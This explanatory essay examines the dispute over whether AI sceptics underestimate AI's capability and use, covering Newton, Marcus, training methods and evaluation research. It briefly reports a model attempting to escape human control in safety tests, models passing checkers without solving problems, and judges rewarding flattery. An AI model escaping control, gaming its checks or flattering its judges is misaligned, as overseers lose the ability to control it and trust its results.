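# Do sceptics underestimate AI? The dispute over what AI can do and how far it is in use

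## What the dispute is about

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers, journalists and AI companies have disagreed about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) is and how much it already matters. Most of the argument concerns generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images and computer code. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn the patterns of language from vast amounts of text. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps, a division that later writers kept returning to. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he wrote that one camp holds that AI "is fake and sucks" and the other, his own, that it is "real and dangerous". He accused the first camp of refusing to admit how capable AI already was or how far it had spread through society.

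Replies came within days. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, complained that Newton never engaged deeply with his arguments about the limits of language models. Benjamin Riley, another critic, counted at least nine groups of sceptics where Newton had seen one camp. He put the programmer Simon Willison among the "Technical AI Skeptics", a label Willison (2024) thought about right. David Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, argued that AI is real and the hype is manufactured, a position that fits neither camp.

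### Three questions in one

Karpf could concede part of the charge and reject the rest because the charge combines several questions. The first is capability, or what AI can do now under stated conditions. The second is embeddedness, the extent to which people and institutions use AI, depend on it and let it make decisions. The third is whether its effects are good. Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. For example, a crude scoring program can do great damage if a welfare office lets it decide who gets paid. A brilliant theorem-prover might have a few hundred users and no effect on anybody else.

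Newton moves between the three in his evidence. He pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year. Those figures measure use and investors' expectations, and are only indirect evidence of what the systems can do. His list of ten things AI had done in 2024 is more direct evidence of capability. It includes piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh and detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. It also includes hundreds of thousands of people forming intimate relationships with chatbots, which is evidence of use and possibly of harm. He also used "real" in a partly commercial sense, to mean an innovation likely to sustain a large and profitable industry.

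The word "fake" is just as ambiguous. In a March 2025 newsletter essay, *The AI backlash backlash*, the journalist Max Read asked whom Newton and like-minded columnists were answering. One of his readers, a technology worker and self-described Luddite, replied that by "fake" they meant the AI industry and its finances, and that the technology underneath was self-evidently real. Newton and this reader could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to call AI fake.

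Predictions add more confusion, above all through the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Read complained that in practice people use it for anything from a particularly good new model to the end of the world. His best example is a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, which reportedly defined AGI as a system that could earn investors about $100 billion in profit. Predicting superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, is a stronger claim, and someone can dismiss it as fantasy while accepting everything Newton wrote about the present.

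### Powerful or weak, good or bad

Leaving use aside, the questions of capability and effects make a grid.

| | Effects mostly good | Effects mostly bad |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is powerful, or soon will be** | Sam Altman | Geoffrey Hinton |
| **AI is much weaker than its makers claim** | Yann LeCun | Gary Marcus |

Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in early 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). He has forecast that they will bring great prosperity. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, takes their power just as seriously but warns that people may lose control of them.

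LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents similarly thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun has also dismissed fears of human extinction and expects AI to make people more capable, which puts him in the left-hand column of the table. Marcus thinks the weakness of these models is itself a hazard, because hundreds of millions of people now rely on systems whose honesty nobody can guarantee. He has called AI "wildly overhyped" and wants a dedicated regulator for it. A person's place in the table can change, and Marcus acknowledged in *The growing AI backlash* in 2026 that AI has clear value in coding.

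Both men in the bottom row doubt language models but accept that machines could one day be very intelligent. Marcus told Newton that powerful AI will arrive, but that generative AI is extremely unlikely to deliver it. The grid also has no axis for speed, which makes it hard to place people who regard AI as a normal technology that will matter as electricity did but take decades to change society.

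The word "optimist" blurs the two axes, because it can mean someone who expects AI to be powerful or someone who expects it to be good. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told Barfield that people "very optimistic about how powerful the present techniques are" tend to work for the AI companies. In that sense Hinton is an optimist too, though people wouldn't ordinarily call him one. So is Newton, who expects AI to transform human life, perhaps radically, with great benefits and great harms, and fears what will happen once anyone can download a model as strong as OpenAI's best onto a laptop. It is clearer to keep "optimist" for someone who expects AI to be powerful and, on balance, good, and to call Hinton and Newton alarmed believers.

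### How the systems work

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers cut a huge collection of text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. At *p* = 0.9 the penalty is about 0.1, and at *p* = 0.01 it is about 4.6. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on people's judgements of which answers are better.

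Some sceptics have long argued that a system built to predict words does not understand anything. The usual reply is that a model cannot reliably predict the last line of a long calculation, for example, unless something inside it does the calculation. Knowing how a model was trained is not enough to determine how much of this internal processing it does.

The way developers train models has also changed. Willison (2025) dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released a model called o1. Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and reliably. The model makes many attempts at a problem, often writing out long chains of intermediate steps. A checker marks each attempt, for instance by running code against tests, and training then makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to show the model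 a solution, so in principle it can find methods that no person demonstrated. The weak point is the checker, because a model that passes the tests without solving the problem gets the same reward.

This kind of training favours some subjects over others. A program can be checked by running tests, but no comparable test exists for an essay or for advice on a divorce. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a member of OpenAI's founding team, gave this as one reason for the uneven progress of recent models. His other reason was that business customers pay well for coding and similar technical work, so AI companies assign most of their staff to it. Researchers call the result jagged capability, meaning ability that is very high on some tasks and poor on others that look no harder to a person.

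An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software called a harness runs it and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes the next command. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) describes asking an agent running on Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, to help fix a display glitch in a web browser. The agent built its own screenshot tool and a small logging server to track down the fault.

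Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can never recover from a mistake, it will finish a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step it will finish about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so this calculation is only rough, but it helps to explain how a modest gain in reliability can feel like a sudden jump. Programmers reported such a jump in November 2025, after OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of the year on reinforcement learning for code. Willison (2026) writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that coding agents went from "often-work to mostly-work". In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) describes giving up writing code by hand around then, after almost four decades of programming.

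Someone whose experience of AI is a free chatbot may have seen none of this. By August 2026 free users of ChatGPT could send unlimited text messages, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT*, so free and paying users differ less in how much they can chat than in which model answers them. In October OpenAI put free users on a light model, GPT-6 Luna, and most subscribers on the stronger GPT-6 Sol, while the highest thinking setting ran on a third model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers*. Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous* gives a rough measure of the difference, using OpenAI's own test of web research. The paid model led the free one by about a dozen points in both GPT-6 and the previous generation, several times the 1.5 to 2.4 points gained by moving from one generation to the next.

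People's impressions of AI can even depend on which feature of a company's products they use. In April 2026 Willison noticed that ChatGPT's voice mode said its knowledge ended in April 2024, and concluded that it ran on a much older and weaker model than people would expect of an AI they can talk to. In his post, Karpathy contrasted that voice mode, which would "fumble the dumbest questions", with OpenAI's paid coding agent, which could work for an hour and restructure an entire code base. Both observations were accurate, and people were drawing conclusions about AI in general from each.

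### Earlier rounds

The argument is much older than language models. In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its work on AI (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) wrote that researchers believed intelligent activities differ only in complexity, and so concluded from some early successes that a digital computer could simulate any of them. He thought this was a mistake, because people rely on abilities that no one had reduced to rules, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the incidental. He divided intelligent activity into four kinds and argued that programmers could capture only two. The other two would require an entirely different sort of computer, for which the human brain was the only prototype.

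AI researchers were scathing. The mathematician Seymour Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), mocked the idea that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Sixty years on, Dreyfus's claims have a mixed record. He was right that hand-written rules would not produce a machine that could use ordinary language fluently. But he had also classed chess as beyond digital computers, and a chess program beat him in 1967. Language models now cope with ambiguity and run on digital computers, although nobody wrote their rules down.

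Chess is also the standard example of the AI effect, the tendency for a task to stop counting as intelligence once a machine can do it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute force. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also once central problems of AI, and are now seen as ordinary software. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this an "odd paradox", since it leaves the field with only its unsolved problems. Many in AI think it amounts to changing the test after a machine has passed it. A fairer reading is that people chose chess as a test because skill at it seemed to go with wider intelligence in humans, and then learned that it need not in machines.

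Sceptics can point out that funders cut their support for AI sharply in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, each time after researchers or companies had promised more than they delivered. People in the field call these periods AI winters, and some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" during them.

The last big exchange before ChatGPT came in 2021, when the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that such a model strings words together according to the probabilities in its training text, without reference to meaning. They also warned of energy costs, prejudice absorbed from the web, and readers who mistake fluency for thought, so they belong in the same cell of the grid as Marcus. Their phrase closely fitted the training methods of 2021. It fits less well when a model has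 also learned from many checked attempts at problems, though a defender can answer that the model still only assigns probabilities to tokens.

When Newton wrote, OpenAI's best public model cost $200 a month, and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, was telling people not to trust an early agent with critical tasks. By December 2026 ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 with visuals, interactive features and faster responses*. Subscribers paying $20 a month had been able to use GPT-6 Astra since September, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test. Willison, whom Riley had listed among the sceptics two years earlier, wrote that he did not expect ever to type most of his code by hand again.

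## The charge that sceptics underestimate AI

Newton wrote his December 2024 essay after a conference in Berkeley, California, where engineers, safety researchers and others had debated questions such as whether AI threatens human survival. What struck him, he wrote in Platformer, was the distance between critics who build or study AI and critics who post about it on social networks and in newsletters. He associated the belief that AI is "fake" with the people posting. His argument against them goes roughly like this:

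1. Generative AI is real. Hundreds of millions of people use it, technology companies are investing heavily in it, and it already does useful and surprising things.
2. Critics fix on its failures while developers keep raising the best it can do.
3. AI is already causing harm, and may cause much more as it improves.
4. People who expect AI to fade away take comfort in that and do not prepare.

The argument that AI is real combines claims about how widely AI is used with claims about what it can do, while the argument that contrasts its failures with its improvement is only about what it can do. The remaining arguments are about risk, including the claim that disbelief makes people complacent. Testing a model could not settle that claim because it is about how people behave.

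As evidence of present harm, Newton quoted Amazon's chief security officer, who said that attempted attacks on the company had risen in six or seven months from about 100 million a day to 750 million. It is unclear from the quotation how many of those attempts involved AI. Newton also mentioned OpenAI's report that one of its new models had sometimes tried to escape human control in safety tests.

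Newton then said the other side believes that language models predict words without understanding them, that making them larger brings diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that the industry will therefore never recover its investment. A person could easily hold one or two of these beliefs without the rest. Newton conceded that Marcus, whom he associated with this view, doesn't exactly say that AI is fake.

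### What users, money and applications show

Newton granted that investors sometimes get an entire sector wrong, as they did with clean energy in the 2000s and with cryptocurrency, but he argued that on average they are usually right. That average covers many separate bets, however, and generative AI is closer to one bet that a few companies are making together. Spending can also be rational when success is unlikely. A company with a one-in-five chance of getting back ten times its outlay would double its money on average, but would lose it four times out of five. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, pointed to Cruise, which had just closed its robotaxi business after putting $9 billion into driverless cars.

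So the spending mostly shows what investors hope AI will earn. Newton's description of AI as "real" was partly a commercial claim, so using investors' hopes to support it comes close to assuming the point in dispute.

Use is better evidence, because people tend to abandon a product that never helps them. But Newton counted users in the hundreds of millions and paying customers in the millions, so nearly everyone was using AI without paying. People can also misjudge how much it helps them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI more often than they had predicted and overestimated its benefits on simple tasks. When asked for another word for "enjoy", 54% used AI, although almost nobody had said they would. The technology writer Edward Ongweso Jr., whom Marcus quotes, objected that Newton's figures don't explain why people use these products or why workplaces introduce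 them.

Newton thought his list of applications the most persuasive evidence, and it probably is. He had said that by "AI" he meant generative AI and the language models behind it. Five of the ten items clearly fit:

- a synthetic copy of the voice that a patient had lost to ALS, a paralysing disease
- digital avatars that let persecuted Venezuelan journalists go on delivering the news
- chatbot companions
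- podcasts made from documents
- poems that readers in a blind test preferred to human ones

The other five are catching scams, preserving Indigenous languages, speeding up drug discovery, detecting tuberculosis and reassembling Gilgamesh. None of these necessarily needs a generative model. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can flag a suspicious payment or signs of tuberculosis in a voice without generating text, and Newton didn't say which kind of system was used. The distinction hardly affects whether AI in the broad sense is useful, but it matters a good deal in an argument with Marcus, who doubts large language models in particular and could accept that a fraud detector works well without changing his mind.

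The list also does not show what share of AI projects succeeded. Newton kept a file of such stories, which usually grew by one or two a week, and faster as 2024 went on. That suggests new uses were becoming more common, but the file left out projects that failed.

### The floor, the ceiling and the hype cycle

Newton accused critics of fixating on the easy things AI still gets wrong, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". As an example of AI's most advanced abilities improving, he cited a new version of OpenAI's o1, which beat earlier versions on a series of benchmarks. He called it a possible step towards superintelligence, but not radical progress.

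He took his account of how critics and developers interact from the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), who described an "AI hype cycle" in *My Bet*. In this cycle, somebody releases a model that does amazing things. A critic, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at something trivial and says the task requires true intelligence. Within a few years a bigger model of the same kind does the task, the critics find a slightly harder one, and the cycle repeats.

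One of Alexander's examples is a short story that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave to GPT-3, an OpenAI model, in 2020. A thirsty person with a bad cold, who can't smell anything, pours a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker was dead. Marcus said this happened because the wording made grape juice sound like a poison and the model had no real grasp of what grape juice is. In 2022 Alexander gave the same words to a newer version of GPT-3, and in its continuation the drinker took a sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the taste.

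Alexander retested 15 prompts. The newer model correctly answered between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was. On the six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he scored it four and a half out of six. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a forum post from 2023, reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly.

By that time Marcus's prompts had been on the web for years, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data. Alexander had tried to guard against this by pairing each prompt with a conceptually similar one. A commenter on the 2023 post also rephrased a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well. These checks are reassuring but very small.

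Marcus's *What does it mean when an AI fails?* reports a subtler problem that Davis noticed. Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old model got wrong. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If the second model is given only the questions that the first got wrong, it will get about half of them right, so the score seems to rise from zero to 50% without any improvement. When Davis ran the full set of 2020 questions, he found a smaller gain than Alexander had, and some answers had got worse. But selection can't explain GPT-4's result, because a model with a 50% chance on each of 15 independent questions would get them all right only about once in 33,000 attempts.

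The lists of failures have a similar flaw. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, pointed out that if testers keep only the examples a model gets wrong, the model will score zero on them however good it is. Such a list can show that a weakness exists but not how common it is.

The hype cycle undermines the inference from "this model fails at X" to "models of this kind can't do X". Critics have often made that inference, and it has a poor record. But Alexander accepted that Marcus could still be right about the models lacking humanlike intelligence. He compared Marcus to someone criticising ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot whose makers could fix each fault the critic named without giving it anything like human intelligence. Marcus similarly told Newton that models had learned the published examples without overcoming the general class of error.

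Newton answered his critics within about a week in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, a follow-up for paying subscribers. The public accounts of it come mainly from his opponents. According to Karpf, Newton stood by his two camps and was mainly frustrated that sceptics wouldn't admit how far GPT-4 had advanced on GPT-2. Karpf thought this was partly fair, because sceptics could be seen as having retreated from text to images to video while refusing to acknowledge the pace of progress. Marcus replied that few sceptics denied the rapid gains of 2020 to 2022, and that the question was whether improvement would continue at that rate. His reply is compatible with Newton's point about how far the models had already come.

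### When people tried it, which model, and for what

In April 2026 Karpathy offered a different explanation for the disagreement: people had been using different AI tools. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that he described two groups talking past each other. Some people had tried the free version of ChatGPT, or its voice mode, and judged AI by its silly mistakes. Others were using the latest models inside coding agents for professional work in programming, mathematics and research, where he said progress that year had been enormous. Willison found the voice mode to be about two years behind, so someone who used it could form an out-of-date opinion of AI from a current product.

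Karpathy's account covers when people last tried AI, which tier they used and what they used it for. Only the timing and the tier clearly support Newton. Someone who last tried a free chatbot a year ago does have an outdated view. But someone who pays for the best model and mostly wants help with speeches and family problems may be right that it has improved little for those uses. A programmer who tells this person that AI has been transformed is also generalising from a narrow sample.

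The arithmetic of training on verifiable tasks shows why the gains are so uneven. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests. A passing attempt gets a reward of 1 and a failing one gets 0. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training program scores each attempt by its advantage, *A* = *r* − *r̄*, where *r* is the attempt's reward and *r̄* is the average for the group. Here the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The program then adjusts the model to make the steps in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, in proportion to each attempt's score.

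If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time, each with a reliable checker. These are easy to come by in programming and mathematics. But a person or another model has to mark a letter of condolence, and if that judge favours long or flattering letters, the same scoring will train the model to write longer and more flattering ones.

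Karpathy had made the general point in an earlier essay, where he wrote that this kind of automation depends much more on whether someone can verify a result than on whether they can specify how to reach it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would extend the method to every domain, but according to The Decoder, nothing concrete had appeared by the following April.

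People are not good at judging such an uneven system from a few encounters. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people thought a system less accurate after it failed at easy tasks than after it failed at hard ones. This inference is sensible for a person, since someone who can't count the letters in a word probably can't do algebra either, but it can be badly wrong for a language model. It probably also gives viral clips of chatbots failing at riddles more influence than they deserve.

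The same habit can make people trust AI too much. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of people using a model's right and wrong answers to guess where else it would succeed. It found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it, because people misjudge what it does well. Participants in the 2023 experiment also tended to overestimate AI's performance relative to their own.

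### Do sceptics judge AI by older models?

Some researchers made a version of Newton's charge before ChatGPT existed. Bowman, then at New York University, used the word "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that imply the best systems are much less capable than they are. He took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a 2018 model. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, reached 96%.

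*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) comes closest to testing the charge. It examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, using an index of capability on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models was growing by about four points a year. Its size is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Despite the gap, about half of all abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

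If sceptical researchers were singling out old systems to test, papers with negative conclusions should have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for this pattern and did not find it. After allowing for subject and year, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in the negative papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. This is an indirect test, since a researcher who reports that a chatbot failed at diagnosis is not necessarily a sceptic about AI. Still, the result counts against the idea that negative findings come from unusually outdated models.

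Even so, old models can distort the overall picture. If GPT-4 could do a task in 2023, a reader in 2026 can usually assume that the best current models can do it too, but a reader learns very little about current models from a task GPT-4 failed. Negative results therefore go out of date faster than positive ones, and someone who takes the literature at face value will tend to underestimate AI even if every researcher was fair. The size of this effect is unclear because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun the old tests on new models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a smaller audit of 40 records, also warns that a model's age doesn't by itself make a finding obsolete.

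In medicine, readers who insist on the most rigorous evidence may have the most outdated picture of AI. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured how old the newest model named in each study was when the study was published. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026. Over the whole period, the median was 21 months for randomised trials, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

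Slow trials don't seem to be the main reason for the lag. About 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updated. The trials that named a current family were no further behind than other studies, though there were only 22 of them. A doctor who, for good reasons, trusts only randomised trials could easily be two years out of date.

There is less evidence about the general public. New England Public Media (2026) reported in June that most Americans who use AI have free versions, and that OpenAI at the time moved free users to a weaker model after ten messages in five hours. Many people's impressions must come from weaker models, but this is true of AI's admirers as well as its critics.

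People can dislike AI and still use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that most adults under 30 use chatbots, yet this age group is the most pessimistic, with about half expecting AI to affect society negatively and only 14% positively. But Pew asked about AI's impact, and someone can expect a bad impact precisely because they think AI is powerful.

Comparing the opinions of free and paying users wouldn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that people whose employers pay for a subscription are far more likely to use AI for work than people on free versions. If those with paid subscriptions also thought more highly of AI, the reason could be the better model or the different tasks.

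Some cases fit Newton's description. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a subscriber paying $20 a month describes giving o1, which was already available, some of the requests that Marcus had given GPT-4o. One was for a table of every US state with its population and median income. GPT-4o had left out several states, and o1 listed all 50. But one case is weak evidence about sceptics in general.

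The claim that sceptics doubt AI because they use old or weak models is plausible but untested. To test it properly, researchers could ask people what they think AI can do on specified tasks, record which models they had used and when, and compare their answers with current models' results on those tasks. A stronger test would be to give a random half of a group of sceptics paid access to the best model for a few months and see whether their views changed.

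### Phony comfort

Newton feared that sceptics would look at a $200-a-month version of ChatGPT, see it only as a sign of desperation, and keep believing that AI would soon disappear. He gave no evidence that such people prepare less for AI's dangers. Marcus, his main example, was calling at the time for a dedicated AI regulator, which Newton also supported.

Bowman had explained in more detail how underestimating AI might do harm. If researchers tell a company that its hiring software doesn't understand language, but the company can see that the software does its job, the company will have little reason to believe the same researchers when they correctly warn that the software is biased. Bowman also argued that a field with a poor idea of what its systems can do now will struggle to prepare for stronger ones. Both arguments are reasonable, though he offered no measurements of how often either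 happens.

Newton ended his essay by asking everyone to spend some time planning for a world in which larger models keep getting better. That request was more modest than his charge, and a sceptic could agree to it without conceding anything about what AI can do today. Just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down, someone who puts the chance of very powerful AI at one in ten still has a reason to plan for it.

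## How the sceptics answer

Marcus replied the day after Newton's essay appeared, and spent much of his reply objecting that Newton had attributed to him views he didn't hold. He wrote that AI is obviously real and that he uses speech recognition, satellite navigation and web search almost every day. He called large language models "wildly overrated" and said he rarely feels any need for them, though he accepts that students and programmers use them a lot. He also thinks they are already dangerous, and listed deepfakes, propaganda, covert racism and discrimination in employment, insurance and housing.

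Marcus called Newton's choice between "fake" and "dangerous" a false dichotomy, because these views are compatible. A model that often invents facts is a poor source of information and, for the same reason, would be dangerous to use for choosing military targets. He thought models might soon be used this way, because OpenAI had just agreed to work with the arms company Anduril.

He didn't accept that he was comforting anyone, either. He wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from larger language models, but not "the entire species". He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason to start preparing at once, since a global treaty might take a decade to negotiate. Newton had asked his readers for something very similar.

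Their real disagreement was about how to build powerful AI. Marcus expects language models to survive as one tool among many in hybrid systems, and complained that such systems had attracted far less investment. His example was AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins by combining generative AI with older techniques. He was still making this case in 2026, when he reported in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* on a Tufts University study of robot-control models related to language models. The models could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of rings between pegs, when there were few rings, but failed as the researchers added more. Marcus took this as further evidence that neural networks should recognise patterns and leave much of the planning to classical programs.

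That evidence is weaker than it looks. The shortest solution for *n* rings takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three rings need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. A solver that knows the method but gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will finish three rings about 99% of the time and ten rings about 36% of the time. Failure on large puzzles could therefore mean that a model never learned the rule, or that it learned the rule but makes occasional mistakes in applying it.

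### Fixing an example and removing a kind of error

Newton had pointed out that GPT-4 could answer the questions Marcus had asked to show the mistakes of earlier models. Marcus told Platformer that newer models often get the exact published examples right but "miss slight variations". He said that training a system to fix one mistake is different from building one that no longer makes that kind of mistake. In 2020 he and Davis had written that GPT-3 had trouble with causality and with physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning. In December 2024 he said that nobody had robustly solved any of these problems.

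Researchers can test whether developers have merely patched the published examples by comparing a model's accuracy on published problems with its accuracy on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Patching would raise accuracy only on the published problems, whereas learning the skill would raise both and shrink the gap between them towards zero. Writing new problems that are equally difficult is the hard part.

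Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Yet GPT-4 was almost always wrong with one set of small numbers and almost always right with another, over 60 attempts at each. Models did not have this trouble with control questions, such as how many siblings Alice has, so the errors don't seem to come from arithmetic or reading. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did clearly better, but their results still fluctuated.

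Nezhurina and colleagues also showed how a patch might work by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on data from the puzzle. Its accuracy rose from zero to strong across versions of the puzzle with different numbers. All this supports Marcus, at least for the models of 2023 to early 2025.

The best-known test of this kind is more doubtful. In October 2024 researchers at Apple altered school arithmetic problems, sometimes by adding a clause meant to be irrelevant. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and many people took this as evidence that language models only match patterns. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its added clauses, so Opus wrote new ones. At first the models' accuracy dropped almost exactly as in the original study.

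But many of the clauses weren't clearly irrelevant. In one basketball problem, officials reviewed three of a player's baskets and found that each was worth two points instead of three, so a careful reader would change the total. When GPT-5.5 removed every clause that a sensible person might act on, the drop shrank to between zero and two points. Even GPT-4o's drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the criticism applies to the original interpretation as well as its relevance today.

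The rebuttal also has weaknesses. Only 117 of 945 questions passed the filter, so a drop of a few points could easily go undetected. The filter was also a language model, and it may have removed the very clauses that confuse language models. A second check by Opus kept about three times as many questions and still found no significant drop, but Opus had written the clauses.

Changing the numbers in a problem can cause a similar difficulty. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers are a good test of memorisation but also alter the mathematics. For example, replacing 12 × 5 with 387 × 46 keeps the structure of the problem but makes it harder.

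Two papers offer better evidence that memory still distorts the answers of newer models. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes altered arithmetic problems that looked wrong to human checkers, yet models still gave the expected answer, as if from memory. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names and facts in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models to reason from the text. When the change altered the correct answer, all nine did significantly worse. Scores fell by around 10% on questions that required an inference. When the correct answer stayed the same, results ranged from six points worse to one and a half points better.

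Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested something very like Marcus's "slight variations". In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In their altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed to explain it. They gave 30 such pairs to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, mostly because they answered as if there were a trick. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

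Models that could recite a riddle from its opening words were more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its altered version. This is the mechanism Marcus described, and some of the nine models came out more than a year after his reply. However, none of the nine was using a thinking mode, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, and they were told to give a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best, usually detected that the trick had been removed. Overall, people and models did about equally well.

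*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) provides the clearest test of a whole class of error. Its program invents a line of people, lists in random order who stands directly in front of whom, and asks about the two people at the ends. The rule is the same for four people or a thousand, and the program can produce as many new problems as needed. It also writes a second version of each problem, for instance by changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy".

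With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the problems correctly in the original wording. But it answered both wordings of a problem correctly only 56.8% of the time, so many of its correct answers depended on the phrasing. GPT-5.4, on its high reasoning setting, scored over 99% on both wordings at every length up to 1,024 people. At 2,048, it scored 94% on one wording and 65% on the other.

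Jiang and Zhai caution that the longest problems were presented differently too, so length may not be the only cause. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model followed the whole chain, because the question is always about the people at the ends of the line, and a single statement about one of them is enough to answer it.

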